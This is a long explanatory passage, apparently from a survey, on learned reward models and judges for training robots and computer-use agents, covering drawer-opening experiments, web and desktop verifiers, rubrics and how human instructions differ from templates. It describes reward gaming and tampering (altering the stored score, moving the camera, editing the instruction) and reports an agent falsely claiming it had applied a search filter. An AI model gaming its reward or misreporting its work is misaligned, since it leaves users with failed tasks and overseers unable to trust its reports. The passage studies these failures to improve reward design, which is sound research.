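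### Why optimisation makes the errors worse

If a reward model's mistakes were random, training could still work. In the example above, a success would earn 0.9 on average and a failure 0.1, so training would favour success, though more slowly.

Real mistakes tend to cluster. Suppose the 10% of failures that the reward model accepts are exactly the attempts that open the wrong drawer. Opening the wrong drawer then earns 1, while opening the right one earns 0.9 on average. The policy that maximises this reward opens the wrong drawer every time, so it always fails, but the reward model accepts every attempt. The 10% error rate applied only to the mix of failures that the untrained policy produced.

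Leike and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier Atari experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, who froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. As training went on, the agent's score under the frozen model rose while its true game score fell sharply. Similar failures appeared in other experiments where the reward model didn't keep learning alongside the agent, because nobody corrected the loopholes the agent found.

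### Gaming the reward and tampering with it

Leike and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward hacking. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, as the Atari agent did. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that produces the reward, for example by altering the feedback that trains the reward model, the images the model receives, the model's code, or the stored score.

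A robot that gets full reward for opening the wrong drawer is gaming the reward, while one that gets it by turning the camera towards a drawer that was already open is tampering. Leike and colleagues (2018) give the example of Super Mario World, where a player can run arbitrary code from inside the game, so an agent could in theory write itself a higher score. They considered the known examples of tampering somewhat contrived.

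Reward gaming and reward tampering require different remedies. A more accurate reward model gives the policy fewer errors to exploit, but even one that scores every image correctly gives the wrong reward if someone has moved the camera. Preventing tampering requires secure hardware and software.

Planning can also help, because an agent that judges future outcomes with its current reward model gains nothing by planning to rewrite that model or the stored score. It might still move the camera, since the current model might score the misleading images highly too.

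### Success and wrong-drawer failures rising together

Luo and colleagues provide the best measurements of how policies game language-conditioned rewards. They trained policies for the middle-drawer task in simulation, using either a frozen reward model or the simulator's record of task completion as the reward. Each training run used 5,040 attempts. They then tested the policies on 512 starting positions, using the simulator to determine which drawer had opened.

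The starting policy opened the right drawer in 17.2% of attempts and failed by opening the wrong one in 14.1%. The table shows how these rates changed, in percentage points.

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

By success rate alone, all three rewards would have appeared to work. The results were similar on a real robot arm. In 120 trials per reward, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

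Training made wrong-drawer failures more common even though Robometer scored them slightly lower than successes, with an average of 0.61 versus 0.64. The average across all attempts was 0.32. Most other failures made little progress and scored low, so training replaced them with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

The mathematics is simplest when training maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy then gives each trajectory τ the probability

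p_new(τ) ∝ p_old(τ) · exp(r(τ) / β),

where r is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is large, an outcome becomes more common whenever its average reward is above the average for all attempts.

As a rough illustration, if every attempt earned the average reward for its type (calculated as about 0.18 for the other failures), then with β at 0.5, success would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The measured rates after training with Robometer were about 27% and 25%.

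A smaller β lets the policy move further and makes the very highest scores matter more. In a separate experiment, the policy could choose only among 24 fixed patterns of movement noise. Under one learning algorithm, it settled on the patterns with the highest Robometer scores, which mostly opened the wrong drawer, and success fell. The failure seen in the Atari result therefore also occurs in a system that follows instructions.

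*Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, by contrast, found that true reward rose along with the learned reward, with no reward hacking within its training budget. But it defined hacking as a fall in true reward while the learned reward keeps rising, so it would have missed the drawer problem, where both rose.

### Does accuracy on recordings predict success?

Testing a reward model on recorded attempts takes far fewer resources than training a policy with it. *RoboReward* checked whether such tests predict policy success on three simulated manipulation tasks. It took versions of a reward model from different stages of training, measured each version's error on held-out recordings, and trained policies with each. The correlation between a version's accuracy and its policies' success was 0.83.

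They also compared three kinds of label for training the reward model: success or failure, progress on a continuous scale, and progress in five levels. Policies learned almost as quickly with either kind of progress score as with the simulator's true reward, but much more slowly with the learned success judgements. They chose five levels for their dataset because people can apply them more consistently than a continuous scale.

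The true yes-or-no reward worked well in this comparison, so the problem must lie in the learned version rather than in the sparsity of yes-or-no rewards. A likely reason is that a mistake about success changes the reward from 0 to 1 or back, while a mistake about progress may change it by only one level. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

The correlation of 0.83 is encouraging, but the reward models ranged from untrained to fully trained, and the recordings came from the same tasks as the policies. Ranking such reward models is easier than choosing between two good ones for a new robot. The real-robot results in *RoboReward* are consistent with this correlation, but they cover only two reward models and two tasks.

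An average can also hide the mistakes that training will exploit. In the drawer experiment, Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure was high because most failures were easier to distinguish from successes.

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Suppose a policy produces three answers, and a reward model scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 in the correct order. The reward model is perfectly accurate on these answers, but training on such close scores changes the policy slowly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the rewards across the policy's outputs. Reducing the variance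 by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer.

They confirmed the effect with language models, after putting all the rewards on the same scale. A perfectly accurate reward with low variance improved the policy more slowly than less accurate rewards did. After one pass through the training data, the improvement in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The second correlation is negative partly because the researchers deliberately included the accurate but low-variance reward. Accuracy still mattered in longer training, where inaccurate rewards led to reward hacking.

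Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward model differed from one policy to another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. How strongly this applies to robots is not yet known. For now, low accuracy on recordings is a good reason to reject a reward model, but high accuracy is only weak evidence that it will work well in training.

### Updating the reward model

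The most direct remedy is to keep training the reward model on the policy's latest behaviour, as AGILE does. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compared this with a fixed reward model on real robots, using the same amount of data and policy training for both. Updating the reward model raised success by 20% to 26% over the starting policy and gave results 8% to 12% better than the fixed model did.

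Updating the reward model on the policy's new attempts requires a continuing supply of reliable labels, because a reward model that labelled them itself would repeat its own mistakes. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), which trains language models, alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy. It generates 16 responses to each prompt, pairs the highest-scoring ones with the lowest-scoring ones, and requests judgements on those pairs. This is a sensible use of a limited number of judgements, since a response that exploits the reward model should be among the highest-scoring. However, the judgements in this study came from a simulator, so its results don't show how well people would keep up with the labelling.

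### Ensembles and uncertainty

Another approach is to give the reward less weight where it is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when several models disagree about an action, or when human annotators gave very different ratings in similar cases. Running several models multiplies the computation needed, which is considerable for models that process video.

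An ensemble can detect only the mistakes its members don't share. Robometer and RoboReward 8B both gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer, so combining them would have done little to prevent that error. Leike and colleagues recommended ensembles as a strong baseline, but warned that handling unfamiliar states reliably would need better uncertainty estimates than deep learning could provide in 2018.

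### Checks by people

A person can review just the attempts that the reward model accepts, instead of every attempt. In the earlier example, that means 140 out of 1,000 attempts when the policy succeeds 5% of the time, and 500 when it succeeds half the time. Reviewing therefore takes the least work at the start, when false rewards are most common. It would remove every false positive that the reviewer recognises, but it would not recover the successes that the model rejected.

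Luo and colleagues propose a check to run before training starts. The starting policy makes a few hundred attempts, and a person or simulator labels each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure. If the wrong-object failures get a higher learned reward on average than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make those failures more common.

This rule predicted the outcome correctly in all nine of their studies, and seven of those predictions were made in advance. In one study, a robot had to stack a red cube and sometimes stacked a similar cube instead. The rule predicted trouble for one of three set-ups, and there the wrong-cube rate rose from 20% to 69%. In the other two, the rate fell from 18% to 0%. The check used between 120 and 512 labelled attempts, but it can only find a type of failure that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy already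 produces.

When the check finds a problem, the reward has to change. In simulation, Luo and colleagues put every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its starting position, then rendered the images again and scored those, so opening the wrong drawer earned nothing extra. With this correction, training with Robometer raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. The method needs no labels, but it needs a simulator and an instruction that names the objects to be moved. Given "tidy the bench", it would return every object to its starting position before scoring.

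### Protecting the instruction

The reward model needs the correct instruction as well as an accurate view of the scene. If the agent could change the instruction text, it could replace "tidy the bench" with "touch the bench" and earn full reward by only touching it. Leike and colleagues proposed a separate input for instructions, which would help prevent this.

The reward model should take the instruction directly from the user's request, and the agent should have no way to edit it. This takes little effort, but it is supported only by argument, not by experiments, and it addresses only tampering with the instruction. In the drawer experiment, the reward models received the correct instruction every time and still rewarded the wrong drawer. The separation may also be incomplete when one vision-language model processes both the instruction and the images, because text visible in the scene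 could still affect the score.

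## Judging agents that carry out requests on computers

Robot experiments usually cover only a handful of commands, because each attempt requires a robot, a room and often a person to put things back. An agent that works in a browser or on a desktop needs only software, and people already type their requests to it in ordinary language. *Reward Engine* (2026) gives reconciling spreadsheets, drafting reports and triaging tickets as examples. Training tasks are also plentiful. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with 292,000 tasks for training an agent on live websites and kept only about 2,200.

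These requests don't come with a test of success. For a request like "move my Thursday meetings to Friday unless a client is attending", a programmer could write a script that compares the calendar's database before and after the agent acts to confirm that the right meetings have moved. The script would need a list of clients, access to the database, and a rule for meetings that would clash on Friday, and almost none of this work would help check the next request.

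*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two further problems with such scripts. The code that reads an application's state can stop working after an update, and on a live website the stored answer goes out of date, for instance when a company appoints a new chief executive. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) avoids both problems by training agents on cloned websites, where a program checks each task against the site's database. This makes the rewards reproducible, but someone has to clone each site first.

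### From a verdict to a change in the agent

The alternative is a reward model, which researchers in this field usually call a judge or verifier. It receives the request, the agent's actions, some or all of the screenshots, and often the agent's final message. Most judges return 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Suppose a user has a team meeting, a budget review and a client call on Thursday. The agent drags all three to Friday and reports that it has moved the meetings without clients. The screenshots show three events moving to Friday's column. If the calendar shows attendees only when someone opens an event, and the agent never opened one, the record doesn't show that the call involved a client.

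Most of the recent systems turn verdicts into training with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The agent makes several attempts at the same request from the same starting point, and attempt i receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ,

where Rᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the judge accepts two attempts out of eight, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. Each accepted attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each rejected one gets −0.58. Training then makes everything the agent did in the accepted attempts more likely, and everything in the rejected ones less likely. If the judge wrongly accepts the attempt above, training reinforces moving the client call along with the two correct moves. Yang and colleagues discard groups in which every attempt gets the same reward.

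### From DigiRL to AgentRewardBench

*DigiRL* (2024) was an early demonstration that a vision-language model could act as the judge when training an agent. It trained the agent on up to 64 emulated Android phones at once. The judge's average error against human judgement was 2.8%. The agent succeeded on 67.2% of tasks, compared with 38.5% for the best earlier agent.

WebRL, from the same year, trained its own reward model for websites. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), this model, like AGILE's, learned from the agent's own attempts. *AutoGLM* (2024) describes how WebRL also made new training requests by rewriting the ones the agent had failed into simpler or harder versions.

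DigiRL's low error rate did not carry over to a wider range of tasks. Its judge examines one screen after another until one appears to satisfy the request. In *OS-Themis*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this procedure with eight newer models on 1,409 recorded attempts from phones, desktops and websites, about half of them successful. The most accurate model was right 72.1% of the time. For the five Qwen models, between 33% and 41% of the attempts they accepted were failures. An agent that moved the two internal meetings and then the client call could pass this kind of check because the calendar was correct before the client call was moved.

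*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) was the first broad comparison of automatic judges with human experts. Six experts labelled 1,302 attempts by four agents on tasks from five benchmarks. A second annotator relabelled some of the attempts and agreed on whether the attempt succeeded 89.3% of the time. None of the 12 judges reached 70% precision, so at least 30% of the attempts that each judge accepted were failures. The most precise judge, based on GPT-4o, recognised 83.1% of the successes.

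The benchmarks' own scripts erred in the other direction, rejecting 44.1% of successful attempts. Of the attempts they accepted, 83.8% were successful. Such errors can change which agent appears better. On WebArena, the experts put GPT-4o's success rate at 42.3% and Qwen2.5-VL's at 33.3%, while the scripts gave rates of 25.6% and 29.5%.

### Why scripts reject good work

Many of these errors come from matching text. One WebArena task asks for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered with a full sentence that named Acadia National Park, and the script rejected the answer because it accepted only those three words.

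Looser matching can let wrong answers pass. *Surfer 2* (2025) counts 176 WebArena tasks that only require the answer to include certain text, and 45 that require an exact match. It also corrects 71 tasks whose stored labels were wrong. A language model that compares the answers can also accept wrong ones. In an example from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), the correct travel time was 63 minutes, and the model accepted an answer of 45 minutes plus 8.

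*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited "fail" verdicts from five benchmarks and found 15.3% of them wrong. In 10.7% of the audited verdicts, the script had rejected good work, and in 4.7% the task was broken, for instance because a website required visitors to prove they were human. These are shares of failure verdicts, so they aren't comparable with the 44% above, which is the share of successes that scripts rejected. Such errors also occur when scripts check the state of the computer instead of the agent's answer. On OSWorld, a desktop benchmark that does this, 8 of the 57 audited failures were good work and 2 were broken tasks.

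For the meeting request, a script might require each meeting to stay at the same time of day. It would then reject an agent that found Friday morning full and moved the budget review to that afternoon.

When a script and a model-based judge disagree about an attempt, the script is often the worse judge. Wan and colleagues compared scripts with a judge based on GPT-5.5 on about 1,000 attempts and found 71 disagreements. A person who didn't know which verdict came from which source sided with the GPT-5.5 judge on 48 of them.

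*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) sets out a sensible standard of evidence for overruling a grading script. Its reviewers preferred records of the application's state to screenshots, and ranked the agent's own account last. By this standard, a reviewer checking whether an agent moved some meetings should rely on the calendar entries rather than the agent's message saying it moved them.

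### Why judges accept failed work

Judges often accept an agent's account of what it did. In one case from Lù and colleagues, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and judged the attempt successful. Judges also miss parts of the request. An agent asked to buy a box of cereal stopped after putting it in the cart, and the judge described this as a purchase.

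Long records make such mistakes more likely. Wan and colleagues gave one judge the screenshot it needed to reach a verdict, along with other screenshots from the same attempt. As they included more of these, the judge's precision fell from 56% to 45%. Meaningless images of the same size did not cause a similar drop, so the cause was the competing content rather than the length.

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) designed their Universal Verifier to address these problems. It breaks the request into criteria and selects the most relevant screenshots for each one. It scores the attempt once from the agent's text alone and once with the screenshots, because a discrepancy may mean the agent made something up. Rosset and colleagues compared it with the judges that come with two web benchmarks, WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, on 106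 attempts labelled by outside annotators.

| Judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% |
| Online-Mind2Web's judge with o4-mini | 40% | 12% |
| Online-Mind2Web's judge with GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% |

A stronger model made the older judges stricter, but they still accepted over a quarter of the failures. On another 140 attempts, the Universal Verifier accepted only 1% of failures, though its designers had used those attempts while developing it.

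The share of good work the judge rejects is less certain. It rejected 62% of the attempts that annotators first marked as successes. After reading its reasons, the annotators changed 34 verdicts, 31 of them from success to failure, and the figure fell to 35%. Some of the changes were clearly right. One annotator, for example, had overlooked a cheaper car in the search results. But the revised verdicts are not an independent test of the judge, because the annotators had read its reasons before making them.

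None of this helps when the evidence is missing from the record. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the judge inspect the application after the agent has finished. The judge writes a list of checks and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved. A second model, the probe, then operates the application to settle the unresolved checks. For the meeting request, the probe could open each event and read the attendee list. The judge fails the agent if any check is violated, so it can stop once a check shows that the call included a client.

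Inspecting an application can change it, so when Wang and colleagues trained the judge by reinforcement learning, they allowed only one inspection per finished attempt and compared rewards across different attempts. Verdicts reached without inspection received a larger reward if correct and a larger penalty if wrong. On OSWorld, the trained judge agreed with the scripts 74.1% of the time without inspection and 82.0% with up to two rounds of it. Averaged over desktop, phone and web tasks, it reached 74.1%, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.4 with a few worked examples in its prompt. A version with about a billion parameters reached 71.6%, so learning what to check mattered more than model size.

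### Outcome, steps or a rubric

A judge can score the final result, each action, or a list of criteria derived from the request. The table shows all three methods applied to the attempt that moved every meeting (the points are invented).

| What the judge scores | Scores for this attempt |
|---|---|
| The outcome | 0, because the client call moved |
| Each step | 1 for opening the calendar, 1 for moving the team meeting, 1 for moving the budget review, 0 for moving the client call, 0 for the false report |
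| A rubric | 4 out of 4 for moving the internal meetings, 0 out of 4 for leaving client meetings alone, which makes 0.5 |

The outcome score matches what the user cares about but doesn't show which action was wrong. Step scores show this if they are accurate. Wan and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter judge found only 33% of the erroneous steps in a test set of difficult attempts, and 44.5% of the steps it flagged were errors.

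The evidence that step scores improve training is mixed. In one experiment, adding the average step score to an attempt's reward raised success on test tasks from 33.6% to 38.8%. Giving each step its own reward changed success by between −10.0 and +10.3 points across six settings. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) cites a clearer gain of 7.7 points on Android tasks from GUI-Shepherd, another model that scores steps.

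A rubric suits the word "unless". Rosset and colleagues mark some criteria as conditional and calculate the score as

points earned / points available,

counting only the criteria that turn out to apply. If no client had been due on Thursday, the second criterion would drop out and the same actions would score 4 out of 4.

The model has to write the rubric from the request alone. When it wrote and scored the rubric in a single step, it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. It also tended to invent requirements. For this request, it might add one to notify the attendees. In Rosset and colleagues' tests, good rubric design accounted for about half of the verifier's improvement in agreement with people.

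They keep the rubric score separate from the outcome. If the calendar blocks all changes and the agent reports this, the agent can earn full marks on the rubric even though the outcome is a failure. They also check separately for unrequested actions, such as deleting a meeting, because no rubric can fully anticipate them. A simpler judge may be of little use for this check. When Lù and colleagues used a judge based on GPT-4o mini to flag side effects, about 93% of its warnings were false.

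Partial credit can be too generous. An agent that moves the client call still scores 0.5, even though the user explicitly ruled that out. To address this, *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) adds forbidden behaviours to each rubric, any of which reduces the whole reward to zero. Moving the client call would be an obvious one to include.

A judge that requires every intermediate step to succeed can reject most successful attempts. OS-Themis picks out milestones in an agent's attempt, checks each one, and has a final model weigh the results. When Li and colleagues removed the final model and required every milestone to pass, the share of successes that the system recognised fell from 82.3% to 5.0%. Agents often recover from mistakes, so they can complete a task despite failing a milestone.

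Rubrics may also make it possible to use smaller models as judges. In *Scaling Agentic Capabilities, Not Context* (2026), GPT-5 wrote a rubric for each task in advance. Small judges that used these rubrics gave better training signals than much larger models that used generic criteria.

### Agents trained on judged rewards

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge an agent's attempts at tasks on live websites. Their 4-billion-parameter agent first imitated 412 successful attempts by a larger model, which brought its average success on three benchmarks to 52.0%. Reinforcement learning raised this to 68.4%. A typical training run needed 43,200 verdicts, which cost about $545, so they also trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to reproduce GPT-4.1's verdicts. The agent trained with this judge reached 68.3%. When an unmodified model of the same size was the judge instead, the agent's rewards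 rose but its success rate was much lower, a clear case of reward hacking.

The absolute success rates are probably too high because these benchmarks also rely on model judges. When Rosset and colleagues rescored a different agent with their stricter verifier, the agent's success rate fell from 74.6% to 37.9% on WebVoyager and from 32.2% to 15.8% on Online-Mind2Web.

Scripted tests avoid using one model judge to confirm another. On AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks scored by scripts, OS-Themis raised a 4-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 45.3% to 51.3%, and to 55.6% in a larger run with 1,024 training tasks. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) found that better judging alone could help about as much. It replaced one overall verdict with separate conditions that all had to hold, and judged each attempt five times. The success rate rose from 72.5% to 77.4%, although the experiment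 doesn't show which change mattered.

Wan and colleagues made the most direct comparison, training agents with either their judge or the scripts as the reward. Averaged over two agents and three applications, agents trained with the judge succeeded on 29.8% of test tasks and those trained with the scripts on 26.5%, even though the scripts also measured success. The difference is nearly three times its standard error, but each application had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks. The agents trained with the scripts did better on the training tasks.

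They also tracked how far the judges' verdicts drifted from the scripts' during training. With their own judge, the share of attempts accepted rose by 13.7 points, of which the scripts confirmed 9.5. With CUAJudge, an older judge, it rose by 30.1 points, of which the scripts confirmed only 5.1. The scripts may have rejected some good work, but that is unlikely to explain CUAJudge's 25-point gap.

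VeriCUA's effect on agents is less certain than its effect on verdicts. The share of tasks an agent solved at least once in four tries rose from 43.9% to 47.1%. That is nine more tasks out of 280, which could be due to chance.

### Who wrote the requests

Few if any of these experiments used requests that people had made for their own purposes. Lù and colleagues took their tasks from researchers' benchmarks, and VeriCUA was also trained on a researchers' benchmark. A Qwen model generated the training tasks for OS-Themis. Wan and colleagues' 10,905 training tasks are more varied, covering 1,473 applications, but people wrote all of them for research datasets.

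Published error rates probably understate how often errors occur in everyday use, because benchmarks need tasks whose results can be checked and so tend to exclude requests where success is hard to determine. When Wan and colleagues selected attempts with unclear outcomes, an independent expert agreed with the final labels only 80.9% of the time.

It also means that the person who decides whether an attempt succeeded is not the person who wanted the task done. Rosset and colleagues told annotators to consider whether "a reasonable user" would regard the task as done, but even careful people can disagree about that. One of their experts reviewed 30 attempts that Lù and colleagues' annotators had labelled as successes and rejected eight. The owner of the calendar could immediately settle such a disagreement about the meeting request, but in a benchmark there is no such person to ask.

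## How human instructions differ from template commands

Suppose someone has taken seven mugs off a shelf to clean it and tells a robot, "put the good ones back where they were, but leave the cracked one out". The template version would be a list of commands, one for each mug, such as "put the red mug on the left of the shelf". The person's instruction is shorter, but a reward model has to work out what the instruction requires before judging whether the robot has followed it.

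### Eight difficulties in one request

People word the same request in many ways. This speaker might have said "pop the decent ones back" or "return the mugs that are still OK". Both describe the same final scene, so the reward model should score that scene the same way for either wording. A model that depends on particular words may fail to reward the robot when it does the task correctly, or reward it when it doesn't.

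"Ones" could refer to several things. If there are also bowls on the worktop, the speaker may or may not want them back on the shelf. A reward model that counts only the mugs will give the full reward to a robot that leaves every bowl behind.

"Good" depends on a standard the speaker hasn't stated. The contrast with "cracked" suggests any mug without a crack is good. But one mug has a chipped rim, which some people would keep and others would throw away.

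The exception reverses what the robot should do with one object. If the robot puts all seven mugs on the shelf, including the cracked one, it has handled six correctly. That looks like 86% success, even though the robot did the one thing the speaker ruled out. Giving separate credit for the exception doesn't work well either, because the cracked mug starts off the shelf and a robot that does nothing would earn that credit.

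Conditions in an instruction change which final scene is correct. If the speaker had said "leave out any that are cracked" and no mugs were cracked, success would mean that every mug was on the shelf. A reward model that had learned to look for a mug left off the shelf would mark this as a failure.

"Where they were" refers to the mugs' location before the attempt. They were already off the shelf when the attempt began, so neither LOReL's pair of first and last images nor a full video of the attempt would show where they had been. References to earlier conversation have the same problem, for instance if "ones" means the mugs the speaker mentioned five minutes ago.

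Vague quantities have no exact boundary. If the speaker says "put a few back", three mugs are probably enough and one is not, but two could go either way. Even exact quantities need a tolerance. In an example from *D&A* (Memmel, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a robot told to measure exactly 16 grams of coffee stopped at 14.8, and the reward model gave it 92%. If the request had been "about 16 grams", the same result might have deserved 100%.

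People also make mistakes. Misspellings such as "the craked one" are easy to understand, but errors of fact are harder to handle. Someone who asks for the cracked mug to be left out may not have noticed that two are cracked, and would probably want both left out. Memmel and colleagues tell their model to take the request literally. It must not rename objects to fit the request or accept an object whose attributes conflict with it. This helps prevent rewards for handling the wrong object, but if someone calls a navy mug black, a robot that moves the mug they meant may receive no reward.

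### What a better language model can fix

A model that understands English well can handle paraphrases and most spelling mistakes, and work out what an exception or a condition requires. The other difficulties arise because the instruction leaves something out.

Suppose two people give a robot the same instruction in front of identical chipped mugs. One person keeps chipped mugs and the other throws them away, so putting the mug back is right for the first and wrong for the second. A reward r(s, c) depends only on the state and the instruction, which are the same in both cases, so the reward must be wrong for at least one person. A better language encoder cannot fix this. The reward model needs a further input h, such as a record of earlier events or the speaker's past choices, giving r(s, c, h).

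| Difficulty | What would resolve it |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase, spelling | A better language model |
| Exceptions, conditions | A better language model, and images that show the crack |
| Several possible referents | The scene or the earlier conversation, or a question if several objects still fit |
| References to earlier events | A record from before the attempt |
| Unstated standards, vague quantities | The speaker's past choices, or a question |
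| Errors of fact | A good guess at the speaker's purpose, or a question |

A photograph of the shelf before cleaning would show where the mugs belong. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey of progress rewards that goal images capture physical details that are hard to put into words, but that someone usually has to prepare the images.

### From templates to human wording in 2020

Hill and colleagues measured how much an agent's performance drops when human instructions replace template commands. In their harder task, the agent had to put one of three objects on a bed or a tray in a simulated room. It trained on commands like "Put a mug on the tray". To collect human instructions, the researchers showed people a room with one red object and one white one, and had them ask for the red object to be put on the white one without mentioning the colours. The resulting instructions contained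 180 different words, compared with 19 in the templates.

The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agent succeeded. Placing a random object in a random place would succeed 17% of the time.

| Language encoder | Template commands | Synonyms for both nouns | Human instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch on whole words | 99 | 3 | 36 |
| BERT, a language model pretrained on text | 99 | 57 | 49 |
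| BERT with an extra trained layer | 99 | 47 | 43 |
| The same, with typing errors added in training | 98 | 70 | 70 |
| People controlling the agent | – | – | 69 |

During training, each character had a 1% chance of being replaced by one from a neighbouring key. These typing errors helped even with the synonyms, which contained none, probably because they kept the extra layer from fitting the templates too closely.

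The best agent did about as well as people who were new to the game, although the comparison included only five people. Some of their failures came from instructions like "Put a toy on the bed" when any of the objects could have been a toy. The researchers probably contributed to this by showing the instruction writers only one movable object, which gave them no reason to distinguish it from others, while the agent had to choose among three.

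These results concern the agent's understanding, not a reward model's, because the hand-written reward function never had to interpret the human wording.

### One-word changes to robot commands

Since 2025, researchers have run similar tests on vision-language-action models, which are vision-language models retrained to output robot movements. Many of the tests build on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks.

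*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that rewording instructions had little effect on these models, but further experiments showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions altogether.

Later tests found large drops in success when commands were paraphrased. *CoBoVLA* (2026) compares published results on LIBERO-Para, a benchmark of paraphrased commands. Models that succeeded on 97% to 99% of the original tasks succeeded on 46% to 76% with the paraphrases. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports scores of 51% to 82% on the same benchmark, and the models that performed best under visual changes were not the ones that performed best with new wording.

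Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, tested single changes to how a command is written. The model π₀.₅ succeeded every time with "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time with "switch on the hot plate". An earlier model, π₀, succeeded in 69% of attempts with "purple eggplant" in the command and 8% without the colour, even though its training had included paraphrases. Writing "pepsi" without a capital letter raised success by 44 percentage points.

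Some of the smaller effects are probably noise, since Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs of wordings on π₀.₅ without correcting for the number of tests. But chance can't explain a difference between 100% and 2% over 50 trials each. The large effects were concentrated in tasks that π₀.₅ had trained on. In those tasks, 44% of the pairs differed significantly, compared with 5% in other tasks. The model seems to have memorised certain phrases.

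Watts and Cui also collected requests from people, typing errors included, which makes theirs the most realistic of these tests. People aged 11 to 85 watched a video of each task, then wrote how they would ask a child, an adult and a robot to do it. π₀ succeeded 23% of the time across 363 different requests, compared with 36% for the standard commands, though there were only 12 of those. Success rose to about 28% when a language model rewrote each request using rules learned from other tasks.

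Exceptions caused even more trouble. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave robots instructions such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". An attempt succeeded only if the robot completed the task and respected the exclusion. In simulation, the π₀.₅ model succeeded 2.6% of the time. After training that linked each negated instruction to positive commands that would satisfy it, the success rate rose to 88.5%. On a real robot, it rose from 12.4% to 88.8%. This shows that robots can learn exceptions without new demonstrations, but the training covered a known list of exclusions, while a person could exclude anything in the room.

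### Have reward models passed the same tests?

Researchers have tested reward models on reworded instructions too, but less thoroughly. Besides LOReL's test with volunteers, there is a small one by Zhang and colleagues for ReWiND. They wrote three rewordings of the instruction for each of 17 simulated tasks, such as "shut the door" for "close the door", and paired all four versions with one successful video of the task. The correlation between ReWiND's rewards and the order of the frames averaged 0.74, compared with 0.60 for the best competitor. When ReWiND was trained without the extra instructions written by a language model, its average fell to 0.52.

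The reported variance across wordings, 0.04, is described as near zero, but it corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.2, so some wordings may have worked much worse than others. The test also used only successful videos, so a reward that rose steadily regardless of the instruction would have received a perfect score.

Tests that reword an instruction without changing its meaning need to be paired with tests that change the meaning, where the score should change too. Scoring every video against every instruction tests this for instructions that describe different tasks, but it doesn't show whether the score changes after a small edit, such as adding the word "except".

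The test in *D&A* is harder because it includes failures. Memmel and colleagues recorded a two-armed robot attempting 14 tasks, and half of its 54 attempts succeeded. The tasks included building a tower of exactly five blocks and unplugging only the white cable. Each task had one handwritten instruction and nine paraphrases by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows how well each model's final scores ranked the attempts, on a scale from −1 to 1.

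| Reward model | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| D&A with GPT-6 Astra | 0.79 |
| D&A with Gemini 3 Flash | 0.67 |
| Robometer | 0.56 |
| RoboReward | 0.43 |
| GVL | 0.27 |
| TOPReward | 0.24 |

D&A prompts a general vision-language model twice, with no extra training. In the first call, the model describes the video without receiving the instruction. In the second, it receives the instruction and the description, writes down what the finished task would look like, and scores each moment against that.

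The separation is meant to stop the model from assuming success. In April 2026, Memmel and colleagues showed GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it to score the robot on "unfolding the shirt". GPT-5.3 wrote a program that rewarded any change between frames, so folding earned as much as unfolding would have.

For the mugs, the second call would have to write down its guess at what "good" means. A person could then read and correct that guess, which isn't possible when a model outputs only a number. But without information that cracks matter, the first call might not mention a hairline crack. D&A reduces this risk by giving the first call a list of objects worth describing. On another benchmark, adding the list raised the ranking score from 0.457 to 0.626.

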